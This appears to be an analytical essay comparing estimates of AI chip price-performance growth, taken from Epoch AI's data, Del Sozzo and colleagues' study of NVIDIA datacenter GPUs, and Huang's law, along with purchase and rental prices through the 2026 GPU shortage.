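In the catalogue, Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, before dividing by price, and that 32-bit speed grew at a similar rate. It lists tensor speeds separately, as an additional improvement, but some entries in the 16-bit series match the chips' tensor speeds. The series uses the H100's ordinary 16-bit speed of 130 teraFLOP/s, but for its successor, the B200, it uses 2,200 teraFLOP/s, the same as that chip's tensor speed. The series therefore shows a 17-fold jump between the two chips, while tensor speed rose only 2.2-fold. AMD's MI300X has the same problem. If the fitted trend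 includes these entries, 36% overstates the growth in ordinary 16-bit speed.

Ordinary 32-bit speed has hardly changed on NVIDIA's leading chips. The catalogue lists 67 teraFLOP/s for the H100 of 2022, 62 for the B200 of 2024 and 80 for the Blackwell Ultra of 2025. Judged by this measure alone, the chips would appear to have barely improved.

### NVIDIA's datacenter chips on their own

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, argue for a narrower sample. They object that Epoch AI's data include many little-used devices and give each as much weight as the chips that do most AI work. They include only NVIDIA's datacenter chips, 102 models released between 2007 and 2025, because NVIDIA has more than 90% of datacenter sales.

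They also object to separate trends for ordinary and tensor units. The two compete for space on the same chip, so a designer can give up some of one to get more of the other. A trend for ordinary units then counts only the loss. They solve this by using one series for each number format, which switches to tensor speed as soon as a chip has it.

They fit a straight line to the logarithm of each measure by least squares. The table shows their results for all the datacenter chips.

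| Measure | Yearly growth in speed | Yearly growth in speed per dollar | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62% | 41% | 2.0 years |
| FP16 with sparsity | 73% | 50% | 1.7 years |
| FP32 | 51% | 31% | 2.5 years |
| FP32 with sparsity | 61% | 40% | 2.1 years |

Sparsity, a feature of graphics chips since 2020, skips zeros in the data. It doubles the theoretical speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero, but not all data meet this condition. Launch prices rose 14.8% a year, so speed per dollar grew much more slowly than speed.

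Del Sozzo and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the top chip from each year, defined as the one with the highest average speed across the 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats among chips with a known price. Speed rose faster across these 18 chips than in the full sample, but so did prices, which rose 22.7% a year. Subtracting the price slope from the speed slope gives yearly gains per dollar of about 38% for FP16 and 29% for FP32, both slightly below the rates for the full sample.

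Whether that difference is real depends on the error in each slope. For a fitted line with slope β,

standard error of β = β × √[(1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2))]

where n is the number of chips and R² is the share of the variation that the line explains. The published values of R² for FP16 speed per dollar are 0.93 for the top chips and 0.90 for the full sample, which has 68 chips with prices. The resulting 90% ranges are 32–43% and 38–44% a year, or doubling times of 1.9–2.5 and 1.9–2.2 years. They overlap too much to show that the top chips improved more slowly per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues use standard errors that allow for uneven scatter, so their own intervals differ somewhat from these.

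### How much of the disagreement is real

Del Sozzo and colleagues present their growth rates as substantially different from Epoch AI's. Their rates for speed are much higher, at 51% a year against 28% for FP32 and 62% against 36% for FP16. For FP32 speed per dollar, the two rates are nearly the same, at 31% and 30%. Datacenter chips gained speed at a higher rate than the chips in Epoch AI's broader sample, but they also became more expensive.

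They also contrast their results with those of Martin Baily and colleagues, who estimated that the cost of computation fell about 24% a year. That study used a database with laptop, desktop, workstation and datacenter chips from NVIDIA and AMD, measured 32-bit speed and left out tensor cores. A 24% annual fall in cost is a 32% annual gain in price-performance, almost the same as the 31% for datacenter chips alone.

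This conversion treats the 24% as a yearly fall, but the study's other rates cast some doubt on that. Speed grew 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which together imply a gain of 1.23 / 0.99 − 1, or 24%, in performance per dollar. The doubling time is 3.2 years instead of 2.5 if the 24% is such a gain, or 2.9 years if it is a logarithmic rate. Average yearly rates do not have to combine exactly, so this check is inconclusive.

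Adjusting for inflation restores a small part of the gap. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust their prices, while Epoch AI did in its 2023 study. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 2.5% a year since 2007. In constant dollars, the annual gains for datacenter chips rise from 31% to about 35% for FP32 and from 41% to about 44% for FP16, giving doubling times of 2.3 and 1.9 years, respectively.

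In later estimates comparing leading datacenter chips, Epoch AI divides the cost of a complete eight-chip NVIDIA server by eight, so the price per chip includes the server and the connections between chips. If the server's share of that cost has changed over time, this series will have a different slope from one that uses bare chip prices, even for the same models. Epoch AI also adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of a general price index, which can change the slope too.

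For FP32, the studies agree much more closely than they appear to, and these differences in method could explain the remaining gap of about five percentage points. For FP16, however, the estimates are 41% and 30% before adjusting for inflation, and the gap comes mainly from the decision to combine ordinary and tensor units.

### What happens at the join

NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speed for those years. This is sensible, because programmers had to emulate 16-bit arithmetic on the 32-bit units. The series switches to ordinary 16-bit speed in 2016 and to tensor speed in 2017. On the V100, the first chip with tensor cores, tensor speed is 120 teraFLOP/s and ordinary 32-bit speed is 16 teraFLOP/s, so the two switches together raise the reported speed by a factor of about eight.

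A step in the middle of a series raises the fitted slope by about 1.5 times the step's size divided by the length of the series. An eightfold step is 0.9 orders of magnitude, so over 18 years it adds 1.5 × 0.9 / 18, or 0.075 orders of magnitude a year. The whole FP16 slope is 0.149 orders of magnitude a year, so the step accounts for about half of the measured gain per dollar. Without it, the doubling time would be about four years.

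The FP32 series has a similar step in 2020, when it moves to a tensor format called TF32. Despite its name, TF32 keeps only 19 bits of each number. On the A100, it is about eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. This step again accounts for roughly half of the slope. These calculations are rough because they assume that the chips are evenly spread over the years.

If TF32 is excluded, performance per dollar on NVIDIA's top chips rose only about 10% a year, which means it doubled about every seven years. Ordinary 32-bit speed grew 35% a year, from 0.35 teraFLOP/s on the C870 in 2007 to 80 on the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, while prices rose 22.7% a year. The close match between the FP32 estimates of 31% and 30% therefore depends on comparing two different kinds of arithmetic. One estimate includes TF32 on expensive chips, and the other counts ordinary 32-bit units on a broader and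 generally cheaper range.

For AI, Del Sozzo and colleagues are right to combine ordinary and tensor-core speeds in one series. Developers who switched to tensor cores got the extra speed, so a series that leaves it out understates the gain. The gain also grew over time. The ratio of 16-bit tensor speed to ordinary 32-bit speed rose from about 8 on the V100 to 15 on the H100 and 35 on the B200, as NVIDIA kept shifting resources to tensor cores.

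These trends are a less reliable guide to the future, because once nearly all of the chip serves one kind of arithmetic, little of it is left to reassign. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at the same rates. They describe lower precision and joining several pieces of silicon into one chip as short-term solutions that may soon bring smaller gains.

The joined series is also wrong for scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the Blackwell Ultra has so few 64-bit units that it drops out of the main FP64 series. These buyers could switch to AMD, whose best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's on 64-bit numbers. A single-manufacturer sample is more uniform, but it omits that option and makes the outlook for scientific computing seem worse than it is.

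### Missing prices and mixed memory

NVIDIA usually announces no retail price for its best datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102 chips. They also had to approximate the Blackwell Ultra's price from a server platform's price, so the end of the series includes a different kind of price from most of the others.

The 68 chips with prices can be checked for bias by comparing their growth in speed with that of all 102 chips. Among the 68, the slope for speed must equal the slope for speed per dollar plus the slope for price. For FP16, these add up to growth of about 62% a year, nearly the same as the rate for all 102 chips, and the FP32 rates also agree to within a percentage point. The chips without prices therefore gained speed at about the same rate as the others, though their prices could have followed a different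 trend.

Prices are also missing more often for chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They are available for only 27 of the 47 HBM chips, compared with 41 of the 55 chips with GDDR, the standard memory for graphics cards. HBM moves data faster and costs more, and NVIDIA uses it in its most powerful models. The per-dollar trends therefore give too little weight to the chips that matter most for training AI.

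NVIDIA's datacenter chips also differ in their type of memory, GDDR or HBM, and this mix affects the pooled trends. Memory bandwidth per dollar, where bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, grew 7.8% a year in the full sample. This is faster than for either type alone; the GDDR rate was 4.6%. HBM chips offer about twice as much bandwidth per dollar on average, so NVIDIA's shift toward them after 2016 steepened the pooled trend. Memory capacity per dollar grew 9.0% a year in the full sample, slower than for either type alone; the GDDR rate was 11.4%. The same shift flattened this trend, probably because HBM chips store less per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied one type of product to avoid composition effects like these.

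Even at the faster pooled rate, bandwidth per dollar took about nine years to double, compared with two for FP16 arithmetic. Programs that constantly fetch data from memory can't use all the extra arithmetic, so their users gained much less than the peak speeds imply. Peak speeds are also calculated at the chip's highest clock rate, which it can sustain only briefly before it overheats.

### When the unit of performance changes

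The most extreme estimates come from "Huang's law", which is named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and has no fixed definition. Epoch AI's 2022 study uses an early version, a 25-fold improvement in five years, which is a doubling every 1.1 years. In 2024 Huang presented a 1,000-fold gain over eight years, which is a doubling every 0.8 years. That gain is measured from the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers with sparsity.

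These two speeds count different operations. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 gives a factor of about four, and sparsity gives another factor of two. The table removes one factor at a time.

| Measure | Improvement, 2016–2024 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As presented by Huang | 1,050-fold | 0.8 years |
| Without sparsity | 530-fold | 0.9 years |
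| Without sparsity, 16-bit numbers throughout | 130-fold | 1.1 years |
| The same, per dollar | 26-fold | 1.7 years |

The last row assumes that prices rose by 22.7% a year, the rate for Del Sozzo and colleagues' top chips, reaching about five times their starting level after eight years. This gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, compared with 2.2 years for those chips over the whole period from 2007. The remaining difference is plausible because Huang's starting point is the last generation before tensor cores.

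Changing the unit therefore accounts for a factor of eight out of the claimed factor of about 1,000, or 30% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The rest is a real increase in speed, though buyers paid higher prices for part of it.

A company that can run its models on 4-bit numbers benefits from the full increase. But this source of growth cannot last, because after 4 bits only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. Epoch AI's sales series corrects for the move to fewer bits by counting bit-operations, so a chip scores the same in two formats if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed.

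That correction works only while the relation holds. On the Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit arithmetic is 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic because NVIDIA gave the 4-bit format extra resources. Measured in bit-operations, the chip is about 1.6 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers. A researcher who switches from 8-bit to 4-bit figures at this chip would therefore record an improvement of about 60% even with the correction, but only buyers whose models work with 4-bit numbers would benefit.

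## What buyers of AI chips paid since 2023

Epoch AI's sales series weights each chip by what customers spent on it, unlike trends fitted to chip catalogs. It covers about $355 billion of purchases from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, across 24 AI chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% interval is 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years.

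### Total performance divided by total spending

For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over all the chips and TPP is Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak speed. This is the same as averaging the chips' performance per dollar, with each chip's share of spending as its weight. In the first quarter of 2023, NVIDIA's A100 took 20.1% of spending, its H100 took 48.4% and all other chips took 31.5%. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, they gave 0.63, 0.80 and 1.28 times the performance per dollar. The average is

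0.201 × 0.63 + 0.484 × 0.80 + 0.315 × 1.28 = 0.92

By the last quarter of 2025 it had reached 2.32. The weights used here come from estimates of actual sales, whereas Coyle and Hampton had to assume the weights in their combined indexes.

The interval of 36% to 66% is probably too narrow. Epoch AI obtained it by resampling the data, which works well when each quarter's deviation from the trend is independent of the last. Here the deviations persist from one quarter to the next. The Durbin–Watson statistic for the twelve quarters is about 0.4, whereas 2 would indicate no correlation between neighbouring deviations.

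### Total Processing Performance

TPP measures bit-operations per second, calculated as a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same.

The measure also matters in US export controls, which set thresholds for total processing performance (TPP). IFP, an American policy institute, calculates that the H100 exceeds these thresholds almost tenfold, and describes NVIDIA's H20 as a downgraded chip designed to comply with them.

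The correction for short formats fails for the GB300, the best-selling chip at the end of the series, because NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra design makes its 4-bit arithmetic especially fast. Epoch AI's table lists the GB300 at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar, at a price of about $43,000 compared with $26,000. These figures imply a TPP about 3.9 times the H100's, or 61,000. The GB300's 4-bit speed of about 15,000 trillion operations a second gives a TPP of 60,000, while its 8-bit speed of about 5,000 trillion gives only 40,000, so Epoch AI appears to have used the 4-bit speed.

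If the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed, a straight line fitted through the twelve quarters rises by about 40% a year instead of 49%, and the doubling time is a little over two years. The 49% rate is right for buyers whose models run on 4-bit numbers, but developers who train models in longer formats gained less.

Peak speed can also understate what buyers gained. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak speed could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

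### New chips replaced old ones

Epoch AI does not publish a breakdown of the growth by chip, but its quarterly table has enough data to calculate one. The table below shows how spending changed. GB200 and GB300 are NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Trainium2 is an Amazon chip, and the TPU v6e is Google's.

| Quarter | A100 | H100/H200 | H20 | GB200 and GB300 | Trainium2 and TPU v6e | Other | Average performance per dollar |
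|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 20% | 48% | – | – | – | 31% | 0.92 |
| 2023 Q4 | 1% | 86% | – | – | – | 13% | 0.89 |
| 2024 Q2 | – | 70% | 10% | – | <1% | 19% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | – | 51% | 10% | 20% | 4% | 15% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | – | 14% | 4% | 60% | 9% | 13% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q4 | – | 1% | – | 79% | 5% | 15% | 2.32 |

Between the first quarter and the last, the combined performance per dollar of the A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 rose from 0.75 to 2.13. That is about 46% a year, or a doubling every 1.8 years, compared with 40% and 2.0 years for all the chips. Most of the difference arises because the "other" chips, which include most of Google's TPUs, raised the first value of the full series more than the last. They had high performance per dollar in early 2023 and made up nearly a third of spending then. A line fitted to all twelve quarters gives almost the same annual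 growth for these NVIDIA chips (51%) as for all the chips (49%).

The H100 line alone gained about 8% a year, a doubling time of more than eight years. A matched-model index, which follows every separately listed chip from one quarter to the next, gives about 7% a year. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the growth between the endpoints. The rest came from spending shifting between chips, mainly to newer models.

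This is a composition effect, but buyers did experience it. A company that bought H100s in early 2023 and GB300s in late 2025 got 2.9 times as much peak performance per dollar with the second purchase. The fall in the H100's real price multiplied performance per dollar by 1.25, and switching to the newer chip multiplied it by another 2.33.

Buyers had little to switch to until mid-2024, and Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew only 6% a year over that period. Buyers did replace the A100 with the H100, which gave 27% more performance per dollar. But H100 sales grew so quickly that the share of the better-value "other" chips fell from 31% to 13% during 2023, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

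The H20 then lowered the average. It gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, since it had roughly 15% of the H100's TPP and cost nearly half as much. Chinese customers bought it because export rules kept them from buying better NVIDIA chips. Without the H20, growth from the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024 is about 12% a year instead of 5%. Part of the flat stretch therefore reflects trade policy rather than slow progress in chip design.

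Average performance per dollar jumped 2.2-fold as Blackwell chips went from no share of spending in the third quarter of 2024 to 72% a year later. It rose only 2% in the following quarter, since few buyers of older NVIDIA chips remained to switch. The series thus covers one full change of generation and the end of an earlier one, which is weak evidence for a steady yearly rate. Such changes alone would sustain growth of 49% a year only if a new chip, with an advantage over its predecessor as large as the GB300's over the H100, took over the market about every two years.

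### Market prices and procurement costs

The prices in the series for NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei chips include the designer's profit, while those for Google's and Amazon's chips are only what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a TPU v6e costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays its partner Broadcom about $4,100 for it. Amazon pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2. The B200, a version of the GB200 that NVIDIA also sells separately, costs about $6,400 to make, but the series prices the GB200 at about $37,000. In the last quarter of 2025, the v6e gave 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200. If both the v6e and the B200 are priced at production cost, the ratio falls to about 1.5. Most of Google's apparent advantage comes from NVIDIA's profit margin, which Google avoids by designing its own chips.

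Google saves money on TPUs, but outside customers must also pay Google's margin, whether they rent TPUs through the cloud or buy them. Google and Broadcom recently began selling directly to outside customers, but the series does not yet include these sales. When it does, it will show both what Google pays and what outside customers pay for the same chip.

Mixing market prices with procurement costs affects the slope of the series as well as its level when the companies' shares of spending change. Suppose a tenth of all spending moved from the GB300 to the v6e within a year. Average performance per dollar would rise by 15% even if no chip improved. If the v6e were instead priced at $7,000, which would give its seller a 75% margin, about the same as NVIDIA's, the same move would add only 5%. The other ten percentage points of the 15% rise would therefore come from comparing the GB300's market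 price with the v6e's procurement cost.

Changes in the shares have limited this problem so far. At the end of 2025, Trainium2 and the v6e accounted for 11% of the performance but only 5% of spending. Errors in their estimated sales also have little effect. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure (*Changelog*, 2026). With the old estimate, average performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 would be less than 2% higher.

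NVIDIA's prices matter much more. Epoch AI estimates them from news reports, analysts' figures and company statements. It then uses a single dollar price for each chip across all quarters, except for the H100/H200 line, which has a new price each January. The data would not show a discount on the GB200 after its first months, or a price rise during a shortage.

The table below shows how the growth between the first and last quarters would change with other plausible prices or with the GB300's 8-bit speed.

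| Assumption | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 40% | 2.0 years |
| GB200 at $33,000 and GB300 at $38,000 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| GB200 at $42,000 and GB300 at $49,000 | 36% | 2.3 years |
| H100 at $24,000 in 2023 instead of $30,000 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 30% | 2.6 years |

The Blackwell prices are the endpoints of Epoch AI's own price ranges. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that an H100 cost $24,000 as part of an NVIDIA server. Epoch AI could not determine whether the chips were available separately at that price during the shortage.

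Jensen Huang's statement that NVIDIA had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025 supports the lower Blackwell prices. Epoch AI, which estimates shipments by dividing revenue by price, got 2.54 million. If its revenue figure is right, the average price was about 15% lower than it assumed. For the H100 and H200, Epoch AI estimated 4.3 million chips, but the disclosed figure was 4 million, which suggests a slightly higher price than it assumed. Both corrections would make growth in performance per dollar faster. But this evidence is suggestive at best, because Huang's numbers are round and Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to the older chips.

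### Why rental prices moved differently

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour. In a balanced market, the rent would cover the owner's costs, much like the user cost in Nordhaus's series. Take a $26,000 H100 that runs around the clock, with interest at 10% a year. If the owner expects it to last five years and writes off the price evenly, the chip costs $0.89 an hour before electricity, the server and the building. With an expected life of three years, it costs $1.29, or 44% more. The rent therefore depends on how soon the owner expects better chips to make this one obsolete, even when the purchase price stays the same.

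Scarcity can push the rent well above that cost, because a cloud company can't quickly add chips. It can also raise the rent of an old chip while newer ones improve. H100 rents show how large these effects are. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the middle half of contract rents at $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023. By October 2025 the range had fallen to $1.45 to $1.95, and by April 2026 it had risen to $2.10 to $2.70.

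At the midpoints of these ranges, a dollar of H100 rent bought about 32% more computing each year from late 2023 to October 2025. Extending the period by six months lowers the rate to 9%. Neither figure measures technological progress, since the chip did not change. The H100's estimated purchase price fell only 13% from 2023 to 2025, far less than its rent, so mixing purchase and rental prices in one dataset could badly distort a trend.

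The recovery in rents was the start of a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes it to a surge in demand for Anthropic's coding tools and for models that anyone can download, and to newly funded AI companies' demand for chips. By February 2026, no H100s were available on demand. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some customers were paying more for long contracts than for immediate use, to secure chips for later. The rents on those contracts therefore include a payment for security of supply as well as for computing.

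Rents kept rising into the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on September 7, up 22% in a month, on the index of Ornn, a trading platform for computing. Customers who could not get enough newer chips had turned to the H100. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices from October 1, by 17% for the H100, to $4.50, and by 21% for the newer B300, to $9.50.

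Newer chips also had a much smaller advantage in performance per dollar when rented than when bought. On Ornn's index in September, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, 2.06 times as much as an H100. It has about 2.3 times the H100's TPP, so a dollar of rent bought only about 10% more peak performance. Per dollar of purchase price, the GB200 gives 76% more. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but rented for $4.56 an hour, 39% more, because it has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with 80. TPP excludes memory, so the H200 looks like worse value by this measure, even for customers who may need the extra memory.

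The gap in rental price between chip generations changes quickly. Tunguz, a venture investor, found that renting a B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than renting an H200 in November 2025, when many new chips came onto the market. By the following spring, the difference was $1.80. Tunguz interprets a wide gap as a sign that older chips are losing value. Here the loss was only relative to the B200, because H100 contract rents were rising too.

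There is still disagreement about how long older chips will remain useful. The investor Michael Burry has argued that large technology companies overstate their profits by writing off AI chips too slowly. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) argues instead that demand for running freely downloadable models can keep older NVIDIA chips profitable. Ornn has a commercial interest in trading computing on such chips, but the rise in H100 rents in 2026 fits its argument. However, high rents during a shortage do not show how long the chips will remain worth running once supply catches up.

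Long-run averages of posted rents can also shift because the mix of chips changes. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median on-demand price in a group of the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Much of that rise probably comes from more powerful chips joining the group, including the B200 and B300, which were not yet on the market in volume in October 2024. Over the same period, the median rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023, and fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older ones.

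### Purchase prices after 2025

Epoch AI's sales series ends in 2025 because its estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so it doesn't cover the 2026 shortage. The extra rent may have gone to the cloud companies, or NVIDIA may have taken part of it by raising chip prices. If NVIDIA raised its prices, a series with only one price per chip would not show the increase.

Supply problems began before the surge in rents. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into one unit, had limited AI chip production in 2025. The processors themselves were not in short supply. By the spring, demand from AI had also pushed up the price of ordinary memory.

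A memory shortage could substantially slow the growth of price-performance. Epoch AI's methodology gives a cost of $10 to $20 per gigabyte for high-bandwidth memory. At $15, the 288 gigabytes in a GB300 cost about $4,300. If that cost doubled and NVIDIA raised the chip's price by only the added cost, the chip would cost 10% more, which would cancel about three months of price-performance growth at 49% a year. If NVIDIA instead kept a 75% margin on the added cost, the price would rise by about $17,000, or 40%, which would cancel about ten months of growth.

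By late November the rental market had begun to weaken. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some AI startups were quietly looking for others to take over capacity they had rented.

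Rents were still higher than at the start of the year, while the price of AI output had fallen steeply. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to low-cost open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The price of a token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, depends on the model's efficiency and the seller's margin as well as on hardware. A fall in token prices is therefore not evidence that computation itself became cheaper in 2026.
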